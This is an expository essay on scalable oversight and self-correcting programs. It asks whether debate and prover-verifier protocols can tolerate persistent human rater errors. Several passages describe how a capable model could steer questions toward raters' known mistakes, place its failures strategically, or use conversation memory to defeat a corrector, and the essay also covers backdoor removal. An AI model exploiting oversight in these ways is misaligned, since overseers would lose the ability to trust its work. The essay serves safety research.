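# Can oversight tolerate a share of wrong human judgments, as self-correcting programs tolerate wrong answers?

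## The question and the ideas it rests on

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for people to check in full. Nearly all of its methods rely at some point on human judgments, such as whether a step is sound or which of two answers is better. Some of those judgments are wrong, and usually nobody knows which. Around 1990, computer scientists faced a similar problem with programs. They found that for certain tasks, they could use a program that was wrong on some inputs to get the right answer on every input. Whether anything similar could work for human judgment is still an open question.

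Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a language model that learns to draft legal contracts. Misplaced commas in contracts have cost companies and governments millions, so a draft is good only if every passage in it is good, and only human judgment can settle whether a passage is good. But paying experts to read an entire contract to label one training example is far too expensive.

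For illustration, suppose that the raters who do read clauses misjudge 5% of them. In a contract of 400 clauses, that makes 20 wrong verdicts. Some bad clauses pass, some good ones fail, and training rewards the model accordingly. A second reading would catch most slips of attention, but many of these errors have other causes. A rater who misunderstands how two exceptions in an indemnity clause interact will misunderstand it again next week, and another rater may well do the same. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated across time and across judges. A *persistent error* is one that recurs each time the same question is asked, so asking again doesn't correct it.

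### A check nobody can afford to run

Theorists start from the check that the overseer would run if it were practical. For the contract, this long procedure, called M, would go through every clause, look up every defined term, ask a lawyer at each step whether the clause does what the client wanted, and combine the answers into one verdict. The lawyer is an *oracle*, a source of answers that M can question but not inspect, and each question is a *query*. In the simplest version, the oracle is a function from questions to yes or no. The same setup applies outside law. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work through a review of the literature on caffeine and learning, where M is the researcher's written plan and a typical query is whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

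This picture assumes that running M in full would give a safe answer but would take too many resources. Irving (2025) states both assumptions in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The first gets less attention but is more demanding, because M has to give a safe answer even when the human in it makes systematic mistakes, as real humans do. Irving thinks this is a lot to assume, and that it is more realistic to start with a procedure that would be safe with an error-free human, or perhaps with one who made only random errors, but is unsafe with real humans. The contract check, with its 20 wrong verdicts, seems to be such a procedure.

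To avoid running M, the overseer turns to the AI systems. A *prover* is a powerful, untrusted party that makes a claim, such as "M would approve this contract". A *verifier* is a weaker party that checks the claim and can make only a few queries. A good protocol lets an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim, and leaves a dishonest prover little chance of convincing it of a false one. Complexity theory has famous results showing that a weak verifier can check computations far too large for it to run. But the proofs work by rewriting the computation as algebra, and nobody knows how to do that for a lawyer's judgment. The main theorems are false once the computation contains a black box such as human judgment, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, so oversight needs its own protocols.

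Provers and verifier both have access to the oracle, but in different senses, as the conference version of the same paper (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) explains most clearly. When the verifier makes a query, a real person answers it, which costs money. When a prover makes a query, it predicts what a person would say, which costs almost nothing, and it need not report the prediction honestly. The theory treats these predictions as accurate. This is awkward when the oracle is fallible, because a model that accurately predicts human verdicts also predicts the wrong ones.

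The best-known protocol is *debate*. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models against each other. Each model states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. For example, one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only one of the very many possible lines of argument. In a later version from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first model writes out every step of M, the second points to one step as mistaken, and the verifier checks only that step. In the contract example, a rater reads only clause 212, and the human workload stays the same whether the document has 40 clauses or 4,000.

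The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. It also depends on the raters judging clause 212 correctly. One of the two models picked that clause, and if the raters are wrong about it, the debate can return the wrong verdict on the whole contract.

Some newer protocols do without the second model. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, have the verifier question a single untrusted prover and spot-check its claims about what the oracle would answer. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by letting the verifier reset the prover to an earlier state. Their example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. Random spot-checks prevent the models from choosing which clause is checked,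 but this requires assuming that M's result would hold despite a small share of wrong answers. The model can still have some influence. In the contract case, it wrote the contract, so it helped shape every question that anyone could ask about it.

### What an error rate measures

Write H(x) for the oracle's answer to a question x, and f(x) for the right answer. The *error set* E contains exactly the questions on which the two differ. The *error rate* δ is the chance of landing in E when someone draws a question from a distribution μ, that is, from some specification of how often each question comes up:

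δ = Pr[H(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from μ.

(Irving writes ε for this rate. The letter δ keeps it apart from the tolerance of a computation, which also goes by ε.)

The function f is harder to define for contracts than for multiplication, where everyone agrees what the right answer is. Human judgment itself defines correctness for a contract, so "the raters are wrong" has to mean something like that the same people, or better-qualified ones, would decide otherwise given more time and help. Irving appeals to roughly this standard when a commenter asks how anyone could measure the rate of wrong judgments, suggesting teams with more expertise who take longer over each question. The definition is weaker where even such a team would go wrong.

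The distribution causes even more trouble, because the error set depends only on the raters, while the error rate also depends on what they are shown. Suppose the raters misjudge half of all clauses that contain a double exception and judge all other clauses correctly. If double exceptions make up 10% of the clauses in ordinary contracts, the error rate on those contracts is 5%. A model trained on these verdicts drifts toward writing double exceptions, because flawed ones often pass and flawed clauses of other kinds never do. Once double exceptions make up 60% of the clauses in its drafts, the error rate is 30%, even though no rater has become worse at the job.

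If no question comes up more than K times as often under the new distribution as under the old one, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of K (K is 6 in the example). But if the error rate starts at 5%, this limit reaches 100% when K is 20 and no longer guarantees anything, and a trained model could easily produce some kinds of text twenty times as often as people do.

Irving draws the same distinction for debate. The *natural distribution* covers the questions that people ordinarily meet, while the *induced distribution* covers the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Strange debating behaviour could concentrate the judge's questions in an unfamiliar region, made up mostly of the small share of natural questions that people get wrong. A low error rate on the natural distribution would then give little reassurance. Overseers can always observe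 the induced distribution by watching the trained models, but they may not know the natural one. They cannot tell from either distribution alone how often people are wrong on it.

In a small experiment in Irving and colleagues' original paper, the same judge had different error rates depending on how its evidence was chosen. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 74.4% of the time when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. Its error rate fell from about 41% to about 26% because an honest player chose half the evidence. In a stricter version, where the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance and the judge chose only between the two claims, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered fairly widely, but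 the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. That clustering is probably an artefact of the rules, which let players reveal only nonzero pixels and so kept the honest player from pointing to a gap. Even so, the judge in this experiment had a low average error rate and could still be fooled dependably.

### The open problem of 2023

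The main theorem in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper already allows for one kind of unreliable judge, or "oracle", whose every answer is a fresh random draw, as if someone picked a rater from a crowd each time. The verifier can ask the same question repeatedly and average out the noise. Persistent errors, where the oracle is consistently wrong on some subset of questions, come up in the closing section. In one version of the problem, "the oracle may make errors on an arbitrary subset of limited size". In the other, it "makes arbitrary errors on a randomly selected subset of queries".

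The two versions differ greatly in difficulty. In the example with 400 clauses and 20 errors, let each clause be one question. Suppose the verdict on the contract depends on whether the liability cap holds, and three different clauses each settle that point, so M can ask about all three and take the majority answer. If the 20 errors are randomly distributed, the probability that at least two of the three answers are wrong is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single question. Asking about more such clauses lowers the probability further. If the errors form an arbitrary subset, there is no probability to calculate, and two of the 20 errors could fall on these three clauses and make the majority answer wrong.

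Human errors are neither placed by an adversary nor scattered by chance. A rater who misunderstands liability caps, for example, will tend to get all three questions wrong together. A guarantee against arbitrary subsets of errors would cover this case and every other pattern of bias within the size limit, without requiring a theory of where people go wrong. A guarantee against random subsets would not cover it, so the arbitrary version is more useful, though harder to get.

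The 0.7% figure assumes that whoever picks the three questions doesn't know where the errors are. A model that has learned the raters' mistakes and influences which questions come up can steer toward those mistakes, even if they fell at random.

### Self-correcting programs, and what is left to settle

Self-correction handles arbitrarily placed errors in programs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the method, which Warmbrand (2003) summarises in *Testing Correcting*. Given a program that is right on most inputs, a *self-corrector* runs it on several inputs, each of which looks random on its own, and computes the answer for the intended input from the outputs. An adversary may place the program's errors anywhere, as long as there are few enough of them, because the errors are fixed before the corrector draws its inputs at random. An overseer would like to treat human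 judgment the same way, but the protection depends on the corrector choosing the inputs itself, and the model being judged often influences which questions the human is asked.

How much of the method carries over to oversight depends first on which tasks allow it. A self-corrector has to work out the answer to one question from the answers to random others, and it is far from obvious that this can be done for a question like "does this indemnity clause cover subcontractors?" It also depends on how high an error rate a scheme can tolerate, measured on the questions raters are actually asked. A method that tolerates 5% won't help if the raters' error rate has risen to 30% on the drafts they are judging.

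The answer also depends on whether a capable model could target the errors that remain. Guarantees from learning theory usually allow a trained system a small share of failures and treat these as randomly spread over the data. In its research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team describes the worst case for safety as a sufficiently advanced model that strategically controls where the failures fall. Similar damage could occur without any intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others in place.

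## How a program corrects its own wrong answers

A fast program for multiplying large numbers may contain so many optimisations that even its author can't be sure it is right. Proving it correct is usually harder than writing it, and a proof about the code doesn't rule out errors caused by a faulty chip. Comparing it with a second program is also risky because, as Warmbrand points out, a mistake that is common among programmers is probably in both. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, treated the program as a black box P that is supposed to compute some function f, and worked only with its answers instead of trying to certify the whole program.

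### Checkers, testers and correctors

A few years earlier, *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) had introduced a more modest tool, the *program checker*, which takes one input x and the program's answer P(x) and decides whether that answer is right. For example, suppose a program returns C as the product of two matrices A and B. The checker picks a random vector v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so the chance of missing the mistake with 20 random vectors is at most one in a million. For matrices with n rows and columns, each comparison takes about n² steps, while schoolbook matrix multiplication takes about n³.

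A checker must accept if the program P is right on every input, and it must reject if the answer it is checking is wrong. If that answer is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept or reject. When it rejects an answer, it does not give the user a correct one.

A *self-tester* estimates the error rate δ of P on random inputs without an independent source of right answers. If δ is below some threshold, a self-corrector can then use P to compute f(x) for any x, even one on which P always fails. The corrector's probability of failing comes entirely from its own random choices, and repetition can make it arbitrarily small.

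The definition needs one more rule, because otherwise a corrector could simply ignore P and compute f itself. The corrector's own work, not counting its calls to P, must therefore be quicker than any correct program for f. The total time, including those calls, should be at most a constant multiple of P's running time. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) later gave some checkers that provably need fewer sequential steps than any program for the function being checked. The same rule makes sense for oversight, since nobody would need to correct the raters if the full check were practical.

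### The linear case

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. One example is multiplication by 17 modulo 100, where the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and sums and products keep only their last two digits. Suppose the program P is meant to compute this function but is wrong on 12 of the 100 inputs. One of them is 36, for which P always returns 0 instead of the right answer, 12 (17 × 36 = 612).

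To find f(x), the corrector draws a number r uniformly at random and computes

P(x + r) − P(r).

If both of P's answers are right, this equals f(x + r) − f(r), which is f(x) by linearity. For x = 36 and r = 55, the corrector runs P on 91 and 55. P correctly returns 47 and 35, and the difference is 12. For r = 8, it runs P on 44 and 8. If 44 is one of the bad inputs and P returns 50 instead of 48, this trial gives 14 instead of 12.

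The corrector draws the query r uniformly at random. The query x + r is also uniform, because for every number y, exactly one r makes x + r equal to y, namely y − x. In the example, each query has a 1% chance of being any given one of the 100 inputs, whatever x is. Each query therefore lands in the error set with probability exactly δ, and the probability that at least one of the two does so is at most 2δ. Adding the probabilities this way doesn't require the queries to be independent, and they are far from it, since anyone who knows x can work out one from the other.

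The corrector repeats the trial with a fresh r each time and returns the most common result. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, does the calculation for a program that is wrong on one input in eight (δ = 1/8), where a single trial is wrong with probability at most 1/4. With 25 trials, which take 50 calls to the program, the majority can only be wrong if at least 13 trials are, and the probability of that is at most about 0.34%. This holds even for inputs the program always gets wrong. With 100 trials, the failure probability is below four in a million.

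The procedure stops working when 2δ reaches 1/2, because a majority of trials may then be wrong. The two-query method therefore tolerates any error rate below 1/4, but it needs many more trials near that limit. At δ = 24%, a trial may be wrong 48% of the time, and reducing the failure probability to 1% takes more than 3,000 trials, which is easy for a fast program but would be hard for a lawyer.

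Products need a little more work because there are two inputs to randomize. To compute xy modulo R, the corrector described by Warmbrand randomly splits x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂. It uses P to compute the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂, then adds the results. Each pair of inputs to P is uniformly random, so at an error rate of 1/16 a trial is again wrong with probability at most 1/4.

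### Polynomials

The same idea works for polynomials over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the integers modulo a prime. Let f be a polynomial of degree d, possibly in many variables. To find f(x), the corrector draws a random direction r and queries the program at the points x + r, x + 2r, ..., x + (d + 1)r, which lie on one line through x. Along that line, f is a one-variable polynomial of degree at most d. Its values at d + 1 points determine it, so the corrector can use them to compute f(x).

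Noubir and Nussbaumer (1996), in *Self-correcting polynomial programs*, give the formula explicitly. The weights are binomial coefficients with alternating signs, so for d = 2 it is

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

For example, if f(x) = x² modulo 101, x = 5 and r = 10, then the values of f at 15, 25 and 35 are 23, 19 and 13. Combining them gives 3 × 23 − 3 × 19 + 13 = 25, which is f(5).

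Each of the d + 1 points is uniformly distributed on its own, so a trial is wrong with probability at most (d + 1)δ. The majority vote works if this bound is below 1/2, that is, if δ is below 1/(2(d + 1)). Blum and colleagues had proved that it works for error rates up to half that limit. The limit is about 17% for quadratics but only 2.4% for degree 20. Asking fewer than d + 1 questions doesn't help, because d answers can't determine the value at x. For any d points other than x, some polynomial of degree d is zero at all of them but not at x.

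Noubir and Nussbaumer also propose asking one extra question per trial. The corrector predicts the value at x + r from the next d + 1 points and discards the batch if the prediction doesn't match what P returned. A single wrong answer always causes a mismatch. By their calculation, this filter tolerates more errors than a plain vote and needs fewer queries. But they multiply the probabilities for the points on a line, which assumes the errors are independent, so the calculation doesn't carry over to errors placed by an adversary.

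### How much error a corrector can absorb

The limit of 1/(2(d + 1)) comes from requiring every answer in a trial to be right. Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991) removed this requirement in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*. Yekhanin, in *Locally Decodable Codes*, presents the improved method as one of three correctors for the same problem. The corrector queries all the points on the random line except x itself, then looks for a polynomial of degree d that fits most of the answers. An efficient algorithm for this search already existed, because engineers face the same problem when they recover data from a scratched disc. If the field is much larger than d, the search succeeds even when slightly less than half the answers on the line are wrong.

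On average, a share δ of the answers on a random line are wrong, but some lines can have a much larger share. An adversary targeting one point x can corrupt half the points on half the lines through x and leave the other lines alone. The overall error rate is then only 1/4, but the corrector fails at x half the time. The method therefore tolerates error rates up to nearly 1/4, whatever the degree.

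Peter Gemmell and Madhu Sudan later removed this weakness by replacing the line with a random curve, x + tr + t²s, where r and s are both random and t runs through the field. Any two points on such a curve are independent, so the errors can't be concentrated on a few bad curves, and nearly every curve has a share of wrong answers close to δ. This raises the tolerated error rate to nearly 1/2. For a polynomial of degree 20 over the integers modulo 1,009, Yekhanin's bounds are as follows.

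| Corrector | Queries per trial | Error rate at which a trial still succeeds more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| Line, every answer must be right | 21 | below 2.4% |
| Line, best fit to the answers | 1,008 | below 24% |
| Curve, best fit to the answers | 1,008 | below about 45% |

At an error rate of 20%, a single curve gives the right answer with a probability of at least 99.8%, but it takes 48 times as many queries as the simplest corrector.

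Coding theory explains why these limits stop at 1/2 or earlier. The values of f form one long list, and P can be treated as a corrupted copy of that list. The *distance* of a class of functions is the smallest share of inputs on which two different members of the class disagree. If δ is less than half the distance, only one member of the class can be that close to P, so the right answer is determined. If δ is exactly half the distance, two members can be equally close to P.

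Multiplication by 17 and multiplication by 67, both modulo 100, show how a tie can arise. The two functions agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one, so their distance is 1/2. Suppose P is correct on the even numbers, gives the answer for 17 on 25 of the odd numbers, and gives the answer for 67 on the other 25. P then has an error rate of exactly 25% whichever function it was meant to compute, and its answers alone can't determine whether f(37) is 29 or 79. For these functions, the simple two-query corrector reaches the theoretical limit.

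Reaching the limit can take more queries when the inputs have less structure. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) studies linear functions whose inputs are strings of n zeros and ones but whose values may lie in any field. Adding a random string r to x can produce a 2, which isn't a legal input, so the trick of asking about x + r no longer works. The paper's method still corrects an error rate of nearly 1/4, but the number of queries grows roughly with the logarithm of n, and the paper shows that hardly any fewer would do.

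When the error rate exceeds half the distance, a corrector can still produce a short list of candidates, which is called *list decoding*. The classic algorithm, by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, works for linear functions from strings of bits to a single bit at any error rate below 1/2. The two-query method fails because each trial has two chances of error, so the algorithm's main idea is to avoid querying P for f(r).

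Suppose P is right on 60% of inputs. The algorithm draws ten random strings and guesses the value of f on each. There are 1,024 ways to guess, and one of them must be right. By linearity, the ten guessed values also give the value of f on every sum of some of the ten strings, of which there are 1,023. For any x, the algorithm can run 1,023 trials, using a different sum as r in each, and each trial needs only one answer from P. If the guess is right, a trial is wrong 40% of the time, and the majority gives f(x) with a probability of at least 97%. The other guesses produce other functions, most of which agree with P too rarely to be worth considering. At most 25 linear functions agree with P on 60% of inputs.

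P's answers can't determine which of the remaining candidates is right, because all of them fit those answers well enough. This didn't matter in the cryptographic problem Goldreich and Levin studied, since anyone could test a candidate directly. Amireddy and colleagues prove a similar result for their wider class of functions, with short lists for error rates close to the full distance, but choosing from a list again requires information beyond P's answers.

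### Starting from an oracle that is mostly wrong

In the last few years, researchers have extended self-correction to much less reliable oracles, which are right on perhaps 1% of inputs. Most of this work concerns *linear problems*, in which f(x) = Mx for a fixed table of numbers M with n rows and n columns. Computing Mx directly takes about n² steps, and researchers ask whether a fast but unreliable oracle can reduce that number for every input.

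*Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022), by Vahid Asadi and three co-authors, gave the first general approach. The inputs on which the oracle is right may have no pattern. But if they make up at least some fixed share of all inputs, then adding and subtracting a handful of them produces every vector in some large, regular region. For any x in that region, the corrector can write x as a random combination of other inputs and query the oracle on each. All the answers are right in only a small share of trials, so a majority vote is useless, and the corrector has to identify the right answer another way.

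*Optimal Random Self-Reductions for All Linear Problems* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026) gives a much simpler method, in which the need for outside help is easy to see. The corrector starts with a stock of random vectors z for which someone has already worked out Mz correctly. For a new input x, it asks the oracle for M(x + z) and subtracts the known Mz, which gives Mx if the oracle was right. If the oracle is right on 1% of inputs, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and about 230 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The corrector finds the successful attempt with a quick check, much like the one for matrix multiplication, and this check also relies on values computed in advance. Because the stock is fixed, every attempt will fail for a few inputs, but the procedure is right on about 90% of inputs, and the ordinary two-query method can then correct the remaining errors.

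Over small fields, Hirahara and Shimizu prove that an ordinary (non-quantum) method needs some outside information about M and the oracle, such as the prepared values, to be substantially faster than computing Mx directly. This holds even if the method can look up individual entries of M. A quantum computer doesn't need such information, as *Quantum Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for All Linear Problems* (2022) had already shown. Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu made the quantum method faster in *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026), and concluded that the quantum advantage in the earlier work came mainly from checking answers quickly.

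Correcting wrong answers requires some access to M. Asadi and colleagues give the example of an oracle that always returns zero. If only the first row of M has nonzero entries and all numbers are taken modulo 2, this oracle is right on half of all inputs, whatever the first row contains, so its answers carry no information about which M it is supposed to be computing. Similarly, a rater who approves every clause is right about every good clause, but the approvals carry no information about which clauses are good.

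When a corrector has a list of candidates for Mx and can look up entries in M, choosing between them takes surprisingly little computation. It takes two candidates, finds one position where they differ, and computes the correct value there from a single row of M. It discards the candidate that is wrong at that position and compares the other with the next one on the list, so it never discards the right answer. This closely resembles the version of debate in which the verifier checks only the one step that the models disagree about, except that a rater who reads clause 212 may be wrong, whereas a row of M is always correct.

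The problem is much easier if the oracle returns "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer. In the two-query method, one trial in which the oracle answers both questions is then enough, without a vote. The method works as long as the oracle declines fewer than half the questions, whereas wrong answers have to stay below a quarter. For example, if the oracle declines 40% of questions, each trial succeeds with a probability of at least 20%, and the probability that 25 trials all fail is at most 0.4%. A vote over 25 trials is about as reliable when 12.5% of the oracle's answers are wrong.

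For oracles that give no answer for most inputs, Asadi and colleagues describe a repair procedure that needs neither a quantum computer nor answers prepared in advance. When the corrector gets no answer for a vector, it splits the vector into two halves and tries each. It keeps splitting any half that fails until it can handle the pieces, looking up a single column of M if necessary. It then adds the new result to a list of certified values, which makes more inputs answerable the next time. The procedure takes little longer than the oracle itself.

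This suggests that overseers would gain a lot from raters who recognize when they don't know the answer. But the errors that worry overseers most come from raters who have misunderstood something and feel no doubt about it.

### Four premises

The methods differ in how many errors they tolerate, but the basic corrector, and its extension to polynomials, rest on the same four premises.

1. There is a known, exact relation between the answer to one question and the answers to others.
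2. Each query, taken on its own, has the same distribution as the questions on which δ was measured.
3. The errors are fixed before the corrector makes its random choice.
4. Combining the answers is reliable and much cheaper than answering the question directly.

Exact arithmetic matters because the weights in a correction formula can be large. In a finite field, there are no rounding errors, so large weights do no harm. With ordinary decimal numbers, the weights multiply every small inaccuracy. For a polynomial of degree 20, the largest weight in the formula with binomial coefficients is 352,716, and the weights add up to about two million, ignoring their signs. Answers that are each off by a millionth could therefore give a result that is off by two. Gemmell and colleagues extended self-correction beyond finite fields to polynomials over the rational numbers, but a relation that holds only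 roughly is a much weaker starting point. If people's judgments about a contract follow any rule of this kind, they presumably follow it only roughly.

The third premise protects against an adversary. In Yekhanin's definition, the guarantee holds for every way of corrupting at most a share δ of the answers. The adversary may know x and the corrector's method, but not r. Someone who knew the 25 values of r in advance could defeat the linear corrector by shifting just 13 answers, one in each of 13 trials, by the same amount. Among a billion possible inputs, 13 errors are far too few for random testing to detect.

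The same thing happens if P can remember earlier questions and so isn't a fixed function. After seeing r, it can wait for x + r and answer it wrongly. This is a strange worry for the ordinary programs Blum and colleagues had in mind, but less strange for an AI model that answers a series of questions in one conversation.

The fourth premise concerns the corrector's own arithmetic. In the linear case, this is one addition and one subtraction per trial, which should be reliable. If the subtraction went wrong in 5% of trials, that 5% would be added to the 2δ. With human judgments, someone has to work out what the answers to several disguised questions imply about the original question, which could easily be as hard as answering the original directly.

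### An addition program with 15% errors

It is easy to overlook the second premise, as an example from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, shows. The paper is about removing hidden backdoors from machine-learning models, and it introduces self-correction with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n. P gives arbitrary wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, chosen independently at random. To add x and y, the corrector picks a random u and computes

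P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

The self-corrector uses P to compute x + u and y − u, then uses P again to add the two results, so u cancels out. Each trial relies on three answers from P, so its chance of being wrong is at most roughly 45%. A majority vote over many trials makes the failure probability small.

But these queries aren't uniformly distributed over pairs of numbers. The first query always starts with x and the second with y, and only the second number in each is random. If the first two answers are right, the third query is a random pair among those that add up to x + y. The corrector's queries therefore come from a few small subsets of the n² possible additions, and these subsets depend on x and y.

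This does no harm when the errors are in random places. Every slice then contains about 15% errors, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as n grows, and Goldwasser and colleagues include such a term in their failure probability. But suppose an adversary chooses where the errors go. Let n be 100, and let P be right everywhere except on additions whose first number is 36, where its answer is always one too high. That affects 100 of the 10,000 additions, an error rate of 1%. When the corrector is given 36 and some y to add, the first answer is one too high for every u. The other two answers are right for 99 of the 100 values of u, and in those cases the final result is also one too high. Nearly all the votes therefore go to the same wrong answer, and the corrector fails on these additions even though P's error rate is far below the 15% it tolerates when errors are random.

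The repair is to disguise both numbers. The corrector draws u and v independently and computes

P(x + u, +, y + v) − P(u, +, v).

Each query is now equally likely to be any of the 10,000 pairs, because u and v range over all values independently. If P is wrong on 15% of additions, a trial has at most a 30% chance of being wrong, wherever the errors are. With 25 trials, the majority has at most a 1.8% chance of being wrong. Errors confined to the additions that start with 36 now hardly matter, because each query has only a 1% chance of being one of those additions.

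However, the repaired corrector has to compute x + u, y + v and the final subtraction modulo 100 by itself. P was meant to do this arithmetic, so the repaired version satisfies the second premise but violates the fourth. The original version leaves all the arithmetic to P, so its first query has to contain x undisguised. Multiplication does not have this conflict, because the four-query corrector disguises both numbers using only additions, which take much less computation than the product.

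Goldwasser and colleagues require properly distributed queries for their results. They contrast their approach with *randomized smoothing*, a common defence that runs a model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. Smoothing protects against small manipulations of the input, but an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers in the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input. Every altered copy then gets the same wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy barely changes. Goldwasser and colleagues' method instead queries points that each follow the same distribution as the data used to measure accuracy, so a corrupted neighbourhood is as rare among the queries as it is in the data.

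Asking a rater the same question about a clause in ten wordings is a form of smoothing. It would catch a misreading caused by one phrase, but probably not a deeper misunderstanding.

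## Which tasks allow it, and whether human judgment is one of them

A *random self-reduction* is a rule that lets a corrector work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random-looking questions. Arithmetic has many such rules, and so do some extremely hard problems, but for most questions nobody knows one. Whether a question like "does this study contain a serious methodological flaw?" could have one depends on what conditions the rule must satisfy and what makes it possible in the known examples.

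### The definition

Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, define a *nonadaptive* random self-reduction for a function f by two procedures. Both run in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The first procedure takes the input x and a string of coin tosses r, and produces k queries. The second takes x, r and the right answers to the queries, and computes a value for f(x). Two conditions must hold:

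1. For every x, the value is right for at least three quarters of the possible strings r.
2. For each i from 1 to k, the i-th query has the same distribution for all inputs x of the same length.

Condition 2 applies to each query separately. In the linear corrector, x can be computed from x + r and r together, but not from either alone. The condition also doesn't require uniform queries. For studies, each query could be drawn from any pool of realistic studies, as long as the pool didn't depend on the study in question.

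An *adaptive* reduction makes its queries in rounds, and later queries may depend on earlier answers. Condition 2 then applies only if the earlier answers are right, so one wrong answer in the first round could put every later query in the error set.

If f takes only polynomial time, the second procedure can ignore the answers and compute f(x) directly, so the definition is informative only for harder functions. For easier functions, the previous section's stricter limit on the corrector's own work applies.

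Someone who sees several queries at once may still be able to work out x. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes stronger reductions that prevent this, including one for multiplication. To find xy, the corrector can pick two random polynomials of degree 10, one that equals x at zero and one that equals y at zero. It then asks for the product of their values at 21 other points. The answers lie on a polynomial of degree 20 that equals xy at zero, and any ten of the queries together reveal nothing about x or y. Such protection would be useful if the oracle were an AI model that remembered earlier questions.

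### Problems that have one

The best-known reductions all rely on algebra.

| Problem | How the answer follows from other answers | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function f | f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) | 2 |
| Modular exponentiation, aˣ | aˣ = aˣ⁻ʳ · aʳ | 2 |
| Discrete logarithm to base g | log x = log(x · gʳ) − r | 1 |
| Matrix product | AB = (A + X)(B + Y) − (A + X)Y − X(B + Y) + XY | 4 |
| Polynomial of degree d | Values on a random line determine the value at x | d + 1 |
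| Permanent of an n × n matrix | The same, because it is a polynomial of degree n | n + 1 |
| Complete problems for PP and MODmP | Translation into polynomials and back | Many, in several rounds |

The discrete logarithm needs only one query per attempt. Modulo 11, the powers of 2 run through all the numbers from 1 to 10, and the discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it. For 9 it is 6, since 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9. The corrector might draw r = 7 at random, multiply 9 by 2⁷ to get 8, and query the program for the logarithm of 8. If the program correctly returns 3, the corrector subtracts 7 and gets 6, because exponents wrap around after 10. The query is equally likely to be any of the ten numbers, whatever the original number is. The corrector can also check the result by computing 2⁶ and draw a new r if the check fails, so even a program that is right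 on only 1% of inputs would be good enough.

Modular exponentiation allows self-correction because it turns addition into multiplication. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (Erata, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this and similar relations to protect encryption devices from an attacker who disturbs the chip with voltage glitches or measures its power consumption to learn a secret key. The device, rather than the attacker, chooses random masks for the inputs. It repeats each operation on the masked inputs and takes a majority vote of the results. The masking reduced the information that leaked through power consumption by two orders of magnitude.

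For matrix products, each of the four queries is a uniformly random pair of matrices, so a trial fails with probability at most 4δ. A majority vote works if δ is below 1/8. With the quick check for matrix products, one right trial is enough, which raises the limit to 1/4. Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, start from a program with any fixed success rate, however small. Their method changes A and B in small random steps. After each step, it queries the program for the product of the changed matrices, subtracts the effect of the changes, which takes little computation, and checks the result. If the program is right on 1% of pairs, at most 923 queries give the product of two random matrices with a probability of at least 97%. The four-query identity then extends this to every pair. But the method depends on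 the quick check, and nothing comparable exists for a verdict on a study.

The *permanent* of a square matrix is the sum, over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. If the entries record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Suppose the corrector draws the random direction with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), and works modulo 101. Adding this direction to the matrix once, twice and three times gives permanents of 57, 37 and 51. The formula for quadratics from the previous section gives 3 × 57 − 3 × 37 + 51 = 111, which is 10 modulo 101.

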